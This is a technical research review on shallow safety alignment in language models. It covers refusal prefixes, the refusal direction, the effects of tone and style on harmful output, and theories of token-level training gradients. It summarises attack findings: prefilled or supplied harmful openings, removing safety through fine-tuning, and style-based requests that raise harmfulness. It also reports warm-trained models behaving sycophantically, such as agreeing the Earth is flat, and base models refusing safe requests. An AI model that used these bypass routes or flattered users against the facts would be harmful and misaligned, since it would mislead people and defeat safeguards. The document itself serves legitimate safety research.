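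To study how the models refuse, the researchers also computed the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless instructions, called a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' states made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it nearly eliminated refusals in base Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, as it does in chat models, but not in base LLaMA 1. The two newer base models thus seem to refuse by much the same mechanism as their chat versions, possibly because their training data included chatbot text. However, LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, which may explain some of the difference.

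Comments under the post raise two further possibilities. According to its developers, Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Google filtered unsafe passages out of Gemma 2's training text, which would leave fewer examples of people complying with harmful requests. Another comment reports evidence that the wording of the prompt can greatly change a base model's refusal rate. Pythia-12B, whose public training data predate ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when it also described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. It often refused by claiming not to understand. One commenter suggested that a base model would predict less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

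As Kissane and colleagues note, Llama-2's training data end in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Copied ChatGPT refusals therefore can't explain why supplied openings cut base Llama-2's harmfulness rate by 76% to 97% in Qi and colleagues' experiment. They may have contributed to the result for Gemma, whose data run into 2023. Gemma's rate fell further than Llama-2's after each of the five openings, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to chatbot text.

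Newer base models may have had some safety training during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a pretraining dataset of dialogues made from harmful web pages, in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding regular safety reflections to the pretraining text lowered the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to 2.92%, and a variant of the method lowered it to 1.01%, both without any fine-tuning.

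Even a base model without safety training may refuse often. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports tests of Qwen2.5 base models under a jailbreak that supplies the start of the answer. A keyword search found refusals or cautionary language in 48% of answers from the 14B model and 40% from the 32B model. The search counted warnings as well as outright refusals, so the share of answers that withheld help was probably lower.

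### Answers that are harmless because they are useless

Another possibility is that the openings disrupted the base models' answers more than they made the models refuse. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and Qi and colleagues counted only a 5 as harmful. They counted everything else as harmless, including clear refusals, empty answers, nonsense, and answers with some harmful content that scored a 4.

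Base models write a lot of useless text. With the standard prompt format, base Gemma 2 mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense, so Kissane and colleagues had to change the format. But general incoherence can't explain the drop in Qi and colleagues' experiment. With no opening, the same two base models received the top harm score on 68.6% and 85.4% of requests, so they were coherent enough to give harmful answers most of the time. Incoherence could explain the drop only if the opening itself caused it.

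A refusal opening could plausibly make a base model's answers brief. A model that finishes the sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" may then stop. That answer is harmless, so it counts fully toward the claim that the opening makes harmful text less likely, but it is weaker evidence that the model would keep declining if it wrote more.

The threshold of 5 is a greater concern. If an opening led a model to hedge its harmful answers, and their scores dropped from 5 to 4, the harmfulness rate would fall even though the answers were still harmful. Readers can't tell from the published rates how often this happened.

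Judges' leniency toward apologies, discussed earlier, probably explains little of the result. For leniency alone to produce Llama-2's fall from 68.6% to 14.4%, GPT-4 would have had to overlook 79% of the harmful answers. That is about four times the share of verdicts that changed when a refusal was added in Zhou and colleagues' test.

### Repetitions on newer base models

Wang and colleagues also supplied an opening apology to base Olmo-3-7B. They used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, and the model answered each request eight times. The classifier WildGuard labeled each answer separately for refusal and for harm, which distinguishes refusals from answers that are harmless for other reasons.

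With no opening, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and gave harmful answers to 27.3%. About one in six answers were neither refusals nor harmful, so a low harmfulness rate does not necessarily mean a high refusal rate.

With "I'm sorry" as the opening, all but 7 of about 1,600 answers to unsafe requests were refusals, and WildGuard labeled none of those 7 harmful. The overall harmfulness rate was about 0.1%. WildGuard's input included the supplied words, which may have influenced its labels. However, the published example is a complete and coherent refusal, in which the assistant says it can't help with the request and invites other questions.

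Although "I'm sorry" does not itself state a refusal, it eliminated nearly all harmful responses in Olmo-3, while "I apologize" left about 14% of responses harmful in Qi and colleagues' models. A likely reason is that Olmo-3 learned from text in which "I'm sorry" very often introduces a refusal. When Wang and colleagues searched for the model's most probable openings, "I'm sorry" ranked sixth on unsafe requests but was not in the top 20 on harmless ones. The two experiments also used different requests, judges and wordings, so the gap can't be attributed to the training text alone. But it suggests that whether an apology works as a refusal depends on what usually follows apologies in the text a model learned from.

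The same opening also made the model refuse about 89% of the safe requests, up from 5.5%. When a user asked how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the model explained how in all eight answers with no opening, but refused in seven of eight after "I'm sorry". Qi and colleagues' table covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show this effect. A base model with a refusal opening on every answer may match an assistant's harmfulness rate, but it can't refuse harmful requests while helping with safe ones, as the assistant does.

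Wang and colleagues found similar refusal patterns after "I'm sorry" in two other recent base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B.

The effect also appears in models that don't write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in any order. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." in the blank answer before generation began, at one of five positions. The answers were 128 tokens long, the requests came from a benchmark called StrongREJECT, and a classifier, Llama-Guard-3, judged the results. The harmfulness rates for two base models were as follows, in percent:

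| Position of the refusal sentence | LLaDA-8B, base | Dream-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal sentence | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| Start of the answer | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| One eighth of the way through | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| One quarter | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Halfway | 35.5 | 48.6 |
| Three quarters | 41.9 | 60.4 |

In an autoregressive model, a refusal at the 96th token can't affect the 95 tokens before it. A diffusion model takes the refusal into account when it fills in the words on either side. In LLaDA, which is a diffusion model, even a refusal three quarters of the way through halved the rate of harmful output. Position still mattered a great deal, and a refusal at the start reduced the rate most in both models.

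The results for later positions also reduce the concern that the judge was too lenient. If Llama-Guard-3 labelled answers safe merely because they contained a refusal sentence, it would have done the same for answers with a late refusal, but in Dream the late refusal lowered the rate of answers judged harmful by only 6 points. The classifier might still give more weight to a refusal in the first line.

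These models produced more harmful text after a complete refusal sentence than Llama-2 and Gemma did after the unfinished "I apologize, but I cannot". One possible reason is that a model tends to complete an unfinished refusal, whereas after a period it can begin something else. This is only a guess, because the models, requests and judges also differed considerably, but researchers could easily test it by supplying the same refusal with and without its ending.

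The base models given a refusal opening in these experiments are all open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The results are consistent across six model families, but a much larger base model might continue the same words differently.

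## Polite and agreeable openings that do not refuse

An opening such as "Thank you for asking!" is polite but neither refuses nor agrees to help. There is little evidence on whether such an opening makes harmful text less likely. None of the experiments described so far tested a polite opening, with no refusal or apology in it, on harmful requests against answers with no supplied opening. The closest test supplied only "I apologize", which may have worked mainly because the base models then refused. The other evidence is indirect and comes from studies that changed the style of a prompt or of training examples, and most of them changed something else too.

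### Restyled examples in the prompt

After comparing base models with assistants, Lin and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone could make a base model behave like an assistant. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and a few sample questions and answers before the user's request, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The sample answers typically greet the user, go through numbered points and close with a friendly offer of more help. ChatGPT rated the safety of answers to 200 harmful or adversarial requests from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe). The average scores were as follows, with a dash where there is no result:

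| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain template, no examples | 1.57 | 1.50 | – |
| Plain examples | 1.97 | – | – |
| Plain examples chosen to resemble the request | 2.17 | – | – |
| URIAL, one restyled example | – | 4.88 | – |
| URIAL, three restyled examples | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| URIAL, eight restyled examples | 4.97 | – | 5.00 |
| Assistant version of the model | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

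If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, Llama-2-7B's average of 1.97 would correspond to 24% safe answers, and its average of 4.29 to 82%. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain such a large change.

But Lin and colleagues never varied style alone. URIAL's instructions forbid harmful, unethical or illegal content, "even if it may be helpful", and allow the assistant to decline controversial topics. The prompts with plain examples had no such instructions. The paper has no results for these instructions with plain examples, or for restyled examples without the instructions.

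Some of the sample answers also demonstrate a refusal. In the set of three, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer greets the user, expresses sympathy and then declines with "I cannot assist with that request." The set of eight adds another safety example and others on math, coding, poetry and a procedure. With this set, Llama-2-7B's safety score rose to 4.97, but its scores for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement all fell slightly. The safety gain therefore probably came more from the extra safety example than from any general improvement in the answers.

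The result for Llama-2-70B is more informative because its single example contains no refusal. The question is about types of renewable energy, and the answer opens agreeably with "Hello! Absolutely". Safety still rose from 1.50 to 4.88. The instructions are the more likely cause, since they mention harm and the example doesn't. The example's style could also have contributed by suggesting what kind of speaker was answering. Pythia-12B similarly refused more often when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant. Running the 70B model with URIAL's instructions and no example would have shown how much the example added.

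These scores are also hard to apply to openings because, with URIAL, the model writes its own first words. On a harmful request, it may copy the torture example and begin with sympathy before refusing. The prompt may therefore make refusal openings more common, so the scores don't show what happens after a polite opening that doesn't refuse. Lin and colleagues don't report how the answers began.

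The base model with URIAL had a friendly manner but didn't refuse everything. When a user asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, it began "Hey there!" and listed ten ideas. Llama-2-70B-Chat refused the same request, saying that murder mysteries might cause distress.

### Training on answers that begin with "Certainly!"

Developers often delete boilerplate such as "Certainly! Here's a clear explanation" from the example answers they use for training. *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (Tomar, Nakov and Wang, 2026) tests whether keeping it is useful. The experiments used three of the reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

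For the safety test, they fine-tuned these models on 1,000 examples from UnsafeChain, a dataset that pairs harmful requests with safe responses. GPT-4.1 first rewrote the responses in a uniform format without boilerplate. The researchers then added one of five stock sentences, chosen at random, to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples, and trained a separate copy of each model on each version. They ran similar experiments on math, coding and factual questions. The stock sentences for math introduce a "well-reasoned" or "logically structured" explanation, and four of the five begin with "Certainly!"

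The table gives the percentage of safe answers on four sets of harmful requests, first for training without stock sentences and then for training with one in every example:

| Model | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | WildChat | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.0 → 64.4 | 36.0 → 41.0 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 53.3 → 61.0 |
| 7B | 60.4 → 62.4 | 23.0 → 26.0 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 50.3 → 55.3 |
| 1.5B | 40.0 → 40.0 | 6.0 → 5.0 | 93.5 → 94.0 | 44.7 → 48.7 |

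Tomar and colleagues report a safety gain of up to 6%, although a few of their results are slightly larger. Averaged over the four tests, adding the sentence to every example raised the safe share by 4 percentage points in the 8B model, 2 in the 7B model and 1 in the 1.5B model. These differences are small for tests with about 200 requests each. At a safe share of around 60%, the difference between two independent runs would have a standard error of about 5 points. The JailbreakBench results are more reassuring, because every model trained with the sentences, at every proportion, did better than the same model trained without them.

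The 7B model's score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 45.0% to 37.5%, while the 8B model's barely changed. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, all three models scored lower, and the 8B model fell from 56.5% to 47.5%. On the open-ended version, the 7B model improved by 3.5 points and the other two declined.

Tomar and colleagues explain the effect through the training loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the safety data, the loss averaged 3.58 over all tokens, but 9.18 for "Certainly", 10.55 for "logically" and 11.10 for "revised". A loss of 3.58 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 36, and a loss of 11.10 to about 1 in 66,000. Tokens with a higher loss tend to change the model more during training, so a few opening words could have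 a disproportionate influence. They suggest that such words commit a model early to orderly reasoning or to a policy-compliant answer, which would help with math and safety but interfere with code and facts, where exactness matters more.

The loss figures also cast doubt on this account. Tomar and colleagues averaged them over training runs in which every example had a stock sentence. If a model had learned that four in five math examples begin with "Certainly!", it would have given the word a probability of about 0.8 and a loss of about 0.2, but the average loss on that word in math was 12.60. The models may have barely learned to write these openings, and the paper doesn't report how often they did so when tested. "Certainly" also had a high loss in the coding data, where the sentences brought no clear benefit.

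The evidence for individual words is weaker still. Tomar and colleagues tested the effect of "revised" on its own only in math, by comparing stock sentences with and without it. On grade-school problems, adding the word raised the score in four of nine comparisons and lowered it in five. It is also unclear what the models learned to do with the sentences, because the paper's formula puts them before the user's request while its discussion treats them as the start of the response.

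An agreeable opening generally makes a harmful continuation more likely, and Tomar and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced jailbreaks by suppressing phrases such as "Sure, here is". In their own training data, however, safe answers followed the agreeable openings. If the gain in safety is real, it may come from training on that pairing, and "Certainly!" might have had the opposite effect if harmful answers had followed it.

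### Styles that go with compliance

A harmless style can also make a model less safe. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues studied the styles that users request, such as a list or a poem, in *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each to its harmful core. For example, "Create a list of chemical warfare agents" became "chemical warfare agents". They gave both versions to 36 models with safety training, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

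The measure is the harmfulness rate on the original requests minus the rate on the shortened ones. This difference was positive for 32 of the 36 models. It was largest for Mistral models and small or negative for Llama and Gemma models. It also tended to be larger in models whose attention weights favored the style words over the harmful content (a rank correlation of 0.456).

Shortening a request may remove more than its style, though. "Chemical warfare agents" contains no specific request, so a model might reasonably reply with a harmless definition. Xiao and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they found the same effect in a separate controlled experiment with artificial style phrases.

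Their fine-tuning experiments are more convincing because the researchers chose the training style themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples whose requests all asked for lists, or all asked for poems. The model then gave more harmful answers overall, especially when a harmful request asked for the style used in training. Mixing in examples without style words reduced the effect. Moving the style phrase from the beginning to the end of the request made little difference.

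Xiao and colleagues infer that the model had come to associate the style with harmless intent. Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples rewritten in the style of the other training data. The table shows how fine-tuning the same Llama model on 10,000 harmless examples in each style changed its harmfulness rate on requests in that style, in percentage points:

| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | 50 safety examples in the matching style |
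|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

SafeStyle also left the harmfulness rate at or below its original level for every style in the other two models tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-12B. The models still learned the styles about as well as they did with other safety methods. Without safety examples, training on legal documents raised Qwen's harmfulness rate by 70.5 points, while training on news stories raised Gemma's by only 1.6.

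These styles appear in the request, so the experiments don't directly test the model's opening words, but they show that 50 examples in 10,000 can reverse a style's effect on safety. This fits the Olmo-3 experiment, where "chicken" acquired the effect of "okay" after replacing it in the training text. If courtesy works the same way, a courteous opening should make refusal more likely in a model that learned from courteous refusals, and compliance more likely in one that learned mostly from courteous help.

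### Warm answers, errors and sycophancy

The largest controlled studies of courteous manner tested warmth and mainly measured factual errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote assistants' answers from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

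The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model says "I'm so sorry" and then agrees that the Earth is flat, which is a form of sycophancy. In base Olmo-3, by contrast, "I'm sorry" led to a refusal nearly every time.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, to check whether fine-tuning itself had caused the increase in errors. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Prompting models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training them to be warm. In the first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), these prompts raised errors by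 up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B when users stated false beliefs.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion that warmth caused the declines. They fine-tuned each of three models on three versions of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, with the original answers, warm rewrites, or rewrites in a tone suited to the topic. Training on the original answers often did as much damage as training on the warm ones. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 65% in both cases. They attribute most of the damage to the difference between long chat conversations and short test questions.

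The two control experiments may disagree because their models differ in size. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their cold versions from Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o, while two of Shi and colleagues' three models have 8 billion parameters, and smaller models may lose more from any fine-tuning. The training answers also differed, and cold rewrites are not a neutral baseline because they are more direct than ChatGPT's original answers.

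For harm, Shi and colleagues' design is the more useful because it compares warm and original answers to the same conversations. GPT-4o judged the models' answers to 700 prompts from the safety dataset BeaverTails. The percentages of safe answers were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original answers | Warm answers | Tone suited to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 84 | 79 | 87 |
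| Qwen3-8B | 93 | 87 | 89 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 89 | 86 | 92 |

Warm answers were safe less often than the original answers in Llama (by 5 percentage points) and DeepSeek-R1 (by 3), but more often in Qwen (by 2). With 700 prompts, gaps of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. This comparison therefore gives no evidence that a warm manner makes answers safer, and only slight evidence that it makes them less safe.

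Other results depend on how hard the test is. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused AdvBench's openly harmful requests about as often as the original models did. Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that training for warmth makes models more susceptible to jailbreaks. They suspect that the training data contributes to this as well as the warmth, and propose rewriting the conversations so that a warm assistant calms a disagreeable user, which would show a model that it can be friendly without going along with the user.

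Prompts that assign a personality give similarly uneven results. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models. Agreeable personas made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B notably more sycophantic, but had no effect or reduced sycophancy in some other models.

Tone and agreement also tend to change together in the most recent models. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A prompt telling them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but in seven it also significantly increased failures to acknowledge the user's feelings appropriately. The prompt didn't mention warmth, so the models seem to associate accuracy with coldness. In a smaller test with four assistants, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

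All these studies varied the tone of whole answers. A warm answer differs from a neutral one in hundreds of tokens, and the rewriting may have softened corrections in addition to adding kind words. So we can't tell from these results how a warm first sentence affects the text after it.

### Separating tone from decision

To find out, researchers would have to vary an opening's tone and its stated decision independently. They could supply openings like these on the same harmful requests, along with a condition that has no supplied opening:

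| Tone | Declines | Agrees | States no decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courteous | "Thank you for asking, but I cannot" | "Thank you for asking, and I can" | "Thank you for asking me about this" |
| Plain | "This request is one that I cannot" | "This request is one that I can" | "This request is one that I received" |

Each opening has seven words, so their lengths are roughly equal. Comparing openings within a row shows the effect of the decision with tone held constant, and comparing them within a column shows the effect of tone with the decision held constant. Every cell would need several wordings, because changing a single word can have its own effect, as changing "Sure" to "Surely" did in the nudging experiments.

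An experiment on the tone of openings would best start with a base model and a judge that grades only the content of an answer. It would also need harmless requests, to check whether an opening makes the model refuse everything. The effect of tone may be small, so the experiment would need several answers per request. With only one answer to each of 330 requests and a harmfulness rate near 15%, the difference between two openings would have a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

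Researchers should also record how often the model refuses after each opening, which Qi and colleagues didn't report for "I apologize". If courtesy reduces harm only by leading to refusals, a courteous opening that doesn't say whether the model will comply should reduce harm more than a plain one only to the extent that more refusals follow it.

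## Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

Starting the answer with a few words of refusal makes even a base model much less harmful, so safety training can take a shortcut and change little more than the opening. Qi and colleagues call it shallow safety alignment when training changes the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer, enough to produce a basic refusal.

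Suppose, as an extreme case, that training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0, while the probability of the rest of the answer, given that token, stays at 1. The whole answer then has a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, so the model never writes it on its own. But if someone else supplies the first token, the model always completes the answer.

### Divergence by position

Assistants rely on very few refusal openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI requests, and an assistant version of Gemma-7B began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. This fits shallow alignment but doesn't establish it, because a model with deeper safety training could use stock phrases too. To distinguish the two, we need to see what an assistant does after its answer has begun some other way.

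Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests. They computed the KL divergence between a base model and its assistant version at each position in these answers. In both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the divergence was much higher at the first few positions than at later ones.

Lin and colleagues had found a similar decline with answers that the assistants wrote themselves. Agreement on later tokens is not a concern in that case, because both models will usually refuse after "I cannot". In Qi and colleagues' test, the later tokens follow harmful text, so agreement means that the assistant would continue that text much as the base model would. Sampled answers support this reading. As the researchers supplied more harmful tokens, the assistants' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

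*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for Llama-3.1-8B. On HEx-PHI requests, the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 near the twentieth token.

Fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training also changes its predictions most at the early tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and recorded the gradient at each position, which is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters from training on that token. The gradients were much larger for the first few tokens, and so were the resulting changes in the model's predictions. The harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

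They then repeated the fine-tuning with a constraint that strongly resisted changes at the first five positions and weakly resisted later ones. The constraint lowered the final harmfulness rate from 88.9% to 4.6%, and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma. This is better evidence than the divergence curves because it comes from an intervention. The models still refused nearly all harmful requests, even though they had much more freedom to learn from the later tokens of the harmful answers.

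### Why late refusal tokens teach the model little

Refusals can be long. Qi and colleagues quote one from Llama-2-7B-Chat that has 325 tokens. We might expect training on complete refusals to affect every position, not just the first few.

Lyu and colleagues explain why it doesn't through autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has taken. Their formal definition is stricter. A base model has the property on a set of texts if, for every text x and every small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the model is almost certain of each next token:

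p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c

Computer code is their standard example, because its syntax leaves few choices. They assume the same is true of answers to harmful requests, so once a refusal or a harmful answer is under way, the base model can predict the rest with near certainty. They measured a sharp early rise in probability in both kinds of answer, which fits this assumption.

The next step of the argument concerns the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores z into probabilities:

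pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When a model trains on a refusal, the loss for the correct token y is −ln p_y. Substituting the softmax gives

loss = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and differentiating with respect to the scores gives

∂loss/∂z_y = p_y − 1, and ∂loss/∂zⱼ = pⱼ for every other token j.

A training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives that token, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to that other token's probability. If p_y is already close to 1, all these changes are close to zero.

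Suppose, for simplicity, that the vocabulary has only two tokens. A refusal in the training data contains an early token that the base model considers unlikely, perhaps "cannot", and a late token that it expects, perhaps "request" after "I cannot fulfill your". If one step moves each score by exactly the size of its derivative, the results are as follows:

| | Early token | Late token |
|---|---|---|
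| Probability before the step | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Loss | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Change in the correct token's score | +0.95 | +0.02 |
| Change in the other token's score | −0.95 | −0.02 |
| Probability after the step | 0.26 | 0.981 |

The early token moves the scores 47.5 times as far as the late one. Its probability increases fivefold, while the late token's barely changes.

Real training adjusts the model's parameters, not the scores directly. The gradient for the parameters is the gradient for the scores multiplied by how strongly the scores depend on the parameters. Lyu and colleagues assume that this dependence has an upper limit, so a tiny gradient for the scores implies a small one for the parameters.

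They extend the argument to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. For safety, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful. The DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients of the two answers, multiplied by a common factor. If the model gives a late harmful token a probability of 0.98, that token's gradient is as small as that of the late refusal token in the table, so training hardly lowers its probability.

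The extension matters because Qi and colleagues measured divergence on harmful answers. Training on refusals alone includes no harmful openings, so the near-certainty of late refusal tokens can't by itself explain what the model does after a harmful opening. DPO's training data includes harmful answers, so the argument applies to them directly.

### What the theorem assumes

Lyu and colleagues' theorem requires the model to be nearly certain of later tokens, but they measured probabilities of around 0.5 there. They acknowledge the gap and claim only a "soft" version of the property. The gap matters because, at a probability of 0.5, a training step still raises the correct token's score by 0.5 on the table's scale, a little over half the change for the early token. Late tokens also far outnumber early ones. Five early tokens with changes of 0.95 each total 4.75, while 300 late tokens with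 changes of 0.5 each total 150, although gradients from different tokens can partly cancel.

The theorem gives no guarantee at these values. Its central bound limits the size of the matrix of softmax derivatives to less than √(2ε). This is restrictive at ε = 0.02, where the limit is 0.2, but not at ε = 0.5, where the limit is 1, because the matrix is smaller than that for every softmax distribution. The definition of autoregressive consistency also restricts little unless t_c comes early, because any position past the end of a finite answer would satisfy it.

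A looser version of the argument, that training on late tokens has little effect on whether the model refuses, may still be right. After "I cannot fulfill your", a model may split its probability between "request" and "instructions", so training on one of them produces a sizable gradient. But that gradient changes the model's choice of words, and the model would have refused either way. This version depends on what the tokens mean, which the softmax algebra doesn't capture.

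The theorem also mainly covers the start of training, because its gradient bounds hold for the base model before its first update. To cover a run of many steps, Lyu and colleagues require a learning rate that shrinks as the number of steps grows, which keeps the total change in the parameters under a fixed limit. Late positions then stay close to the base model partly because the whole model has changed so little. The theorem assumes without proof that this small change is enough to teach the model its refusal openings.

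Lyu and colleagues don't report the gradients at each position during safety training. The closest measurement comes from Qi and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning, where early tokens had the largest losses and gradients. That experiment did the opposite of safety training, because it taught an assistant harmful openings to which it had assigned very low probability. The result supports the general principle that fine-tuning changes a model most where the model assigned low probability to the training text.

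### Harmful beginnings are rare in training

Qi and colleagues suggested in 2024 that safety training concentrates on the first tokens because of the text a model sees in training. In one stage, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people. People don't naturally write answers that give the first step for building a bomb and then refuse to continue, so the model gets no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer.

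The stage that uses people's preferences often relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one. If one in 10,000 of its answers to harmful requests began harmfully, a training run with 100,000 answers to such requests would give it about ten chances to learn to recover.

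This explanation doesn't depend on tokens being nearly certain, and it applies directly to the harmful answers in the divergence measurement. It fits DPO less well because the pairs can include complete harmful answers, though those answers may still teach the model mostly about openings. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues) found that what distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones is often in the early tokens.

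The two explanations are compatible, and adding refusals that follow harmful beginnings to the training data wouldn't distinguish between them. These examples would fill the gap that Qi and colleagues describe. They would also contain late tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, and according to Lyu and colleagues, such tokens have large gradients. Both explanations therefore predict that this training would affect later parts of the answer.

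### When later tokens can't change the harm

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that shallow alignment is the best solution to the problem that developers set, and so not a failure of training. The analysis covers training that minimizes

λ × (expected harm) + KL divergence from the base model

where λ sets how heavily harm counts. The second term keeps the model from drifting too far from the base model.

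Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the harm gradient at position t is a covariance, over the possible next tokens, between hₜ and the direction in which moving the parameters makes each token more likely. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the harm term has no influence on that position. Young calls the point after which nothing can change the harm the "harm horizon". Beyond it, the gradient is exactly zero, however good the training method is.

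This supplies what the looser version of Lyu and colleagues' argument was missing. A model can be quite uncertain whether to write "request" or "instructions", but the choice doesn't affect harm, so training to reduce harm creates no pressure to change it.

How much this explains depends on how early the horizon comes. Young measures the influence of a position by its harm information, the share of the variance in harm that becomes settled there. For the invented model from the beginning of the report, which refuses 96% of the time, the opening moves the expected harm from 3.4% to either 1% or 60%. The variance of harm across its answers is 0.0336 × 0.9664, or about 0.0325, and the opening accounts for

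0.96 × (0.01 − 0.0336)² + 0.04 × (0.60 − 0.0336)² ≈ 0.0134

which is 41% of the total. The tokens after the opening account for the other 59%, so in this model training would still have a reason to change them.

For the same reason, calling shallow alignment optimal seems too strong. A few tokens into a harmful answer, a model can usually still stop and refuse, and a judge would often rate the result harmless. Because the harm isn't yet determined at that point, a model at the exact minimum of Young's objective would also tend to refuse there. In practice, training may never bring the model close to that minimum, because the gradient averages over the model's own answers, which rarely begin harmfully. This is a mathematical version of Qi and colleagues' point about reinforcement learning.

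Young also derives that the KL divergence at each position should be roughly proportional to the harm information at that position, which would explain the curves that Qi and colleagues measured. The derivation assumes that λ is small and treats the parameters at different positions as separate. A real language model uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the opening can also change its predictions at later positions.

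### Incomplete learning

Bach and colleagues describe the late positions as undertrained and give two reasons. First, early tokens have shorter chains of dependency and so receive stronger gradients, while gradients for later tokens become diluted as they pass through a longer context. Second, early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

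The claim about dilution is doubtful for current language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which the gradient from the loss at the 200th token passes through the same number of layers as the gradient from the loss at the first. The claim about early tokens is sounder, since gradients from later predictions flow back through the model's processing of earlier text. But those gradients improve the later predictions, and it isn't clear why they would change the model's choice of first word. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by position, but they plot only divergence and token counts, so they don't test the proposed cause directly.

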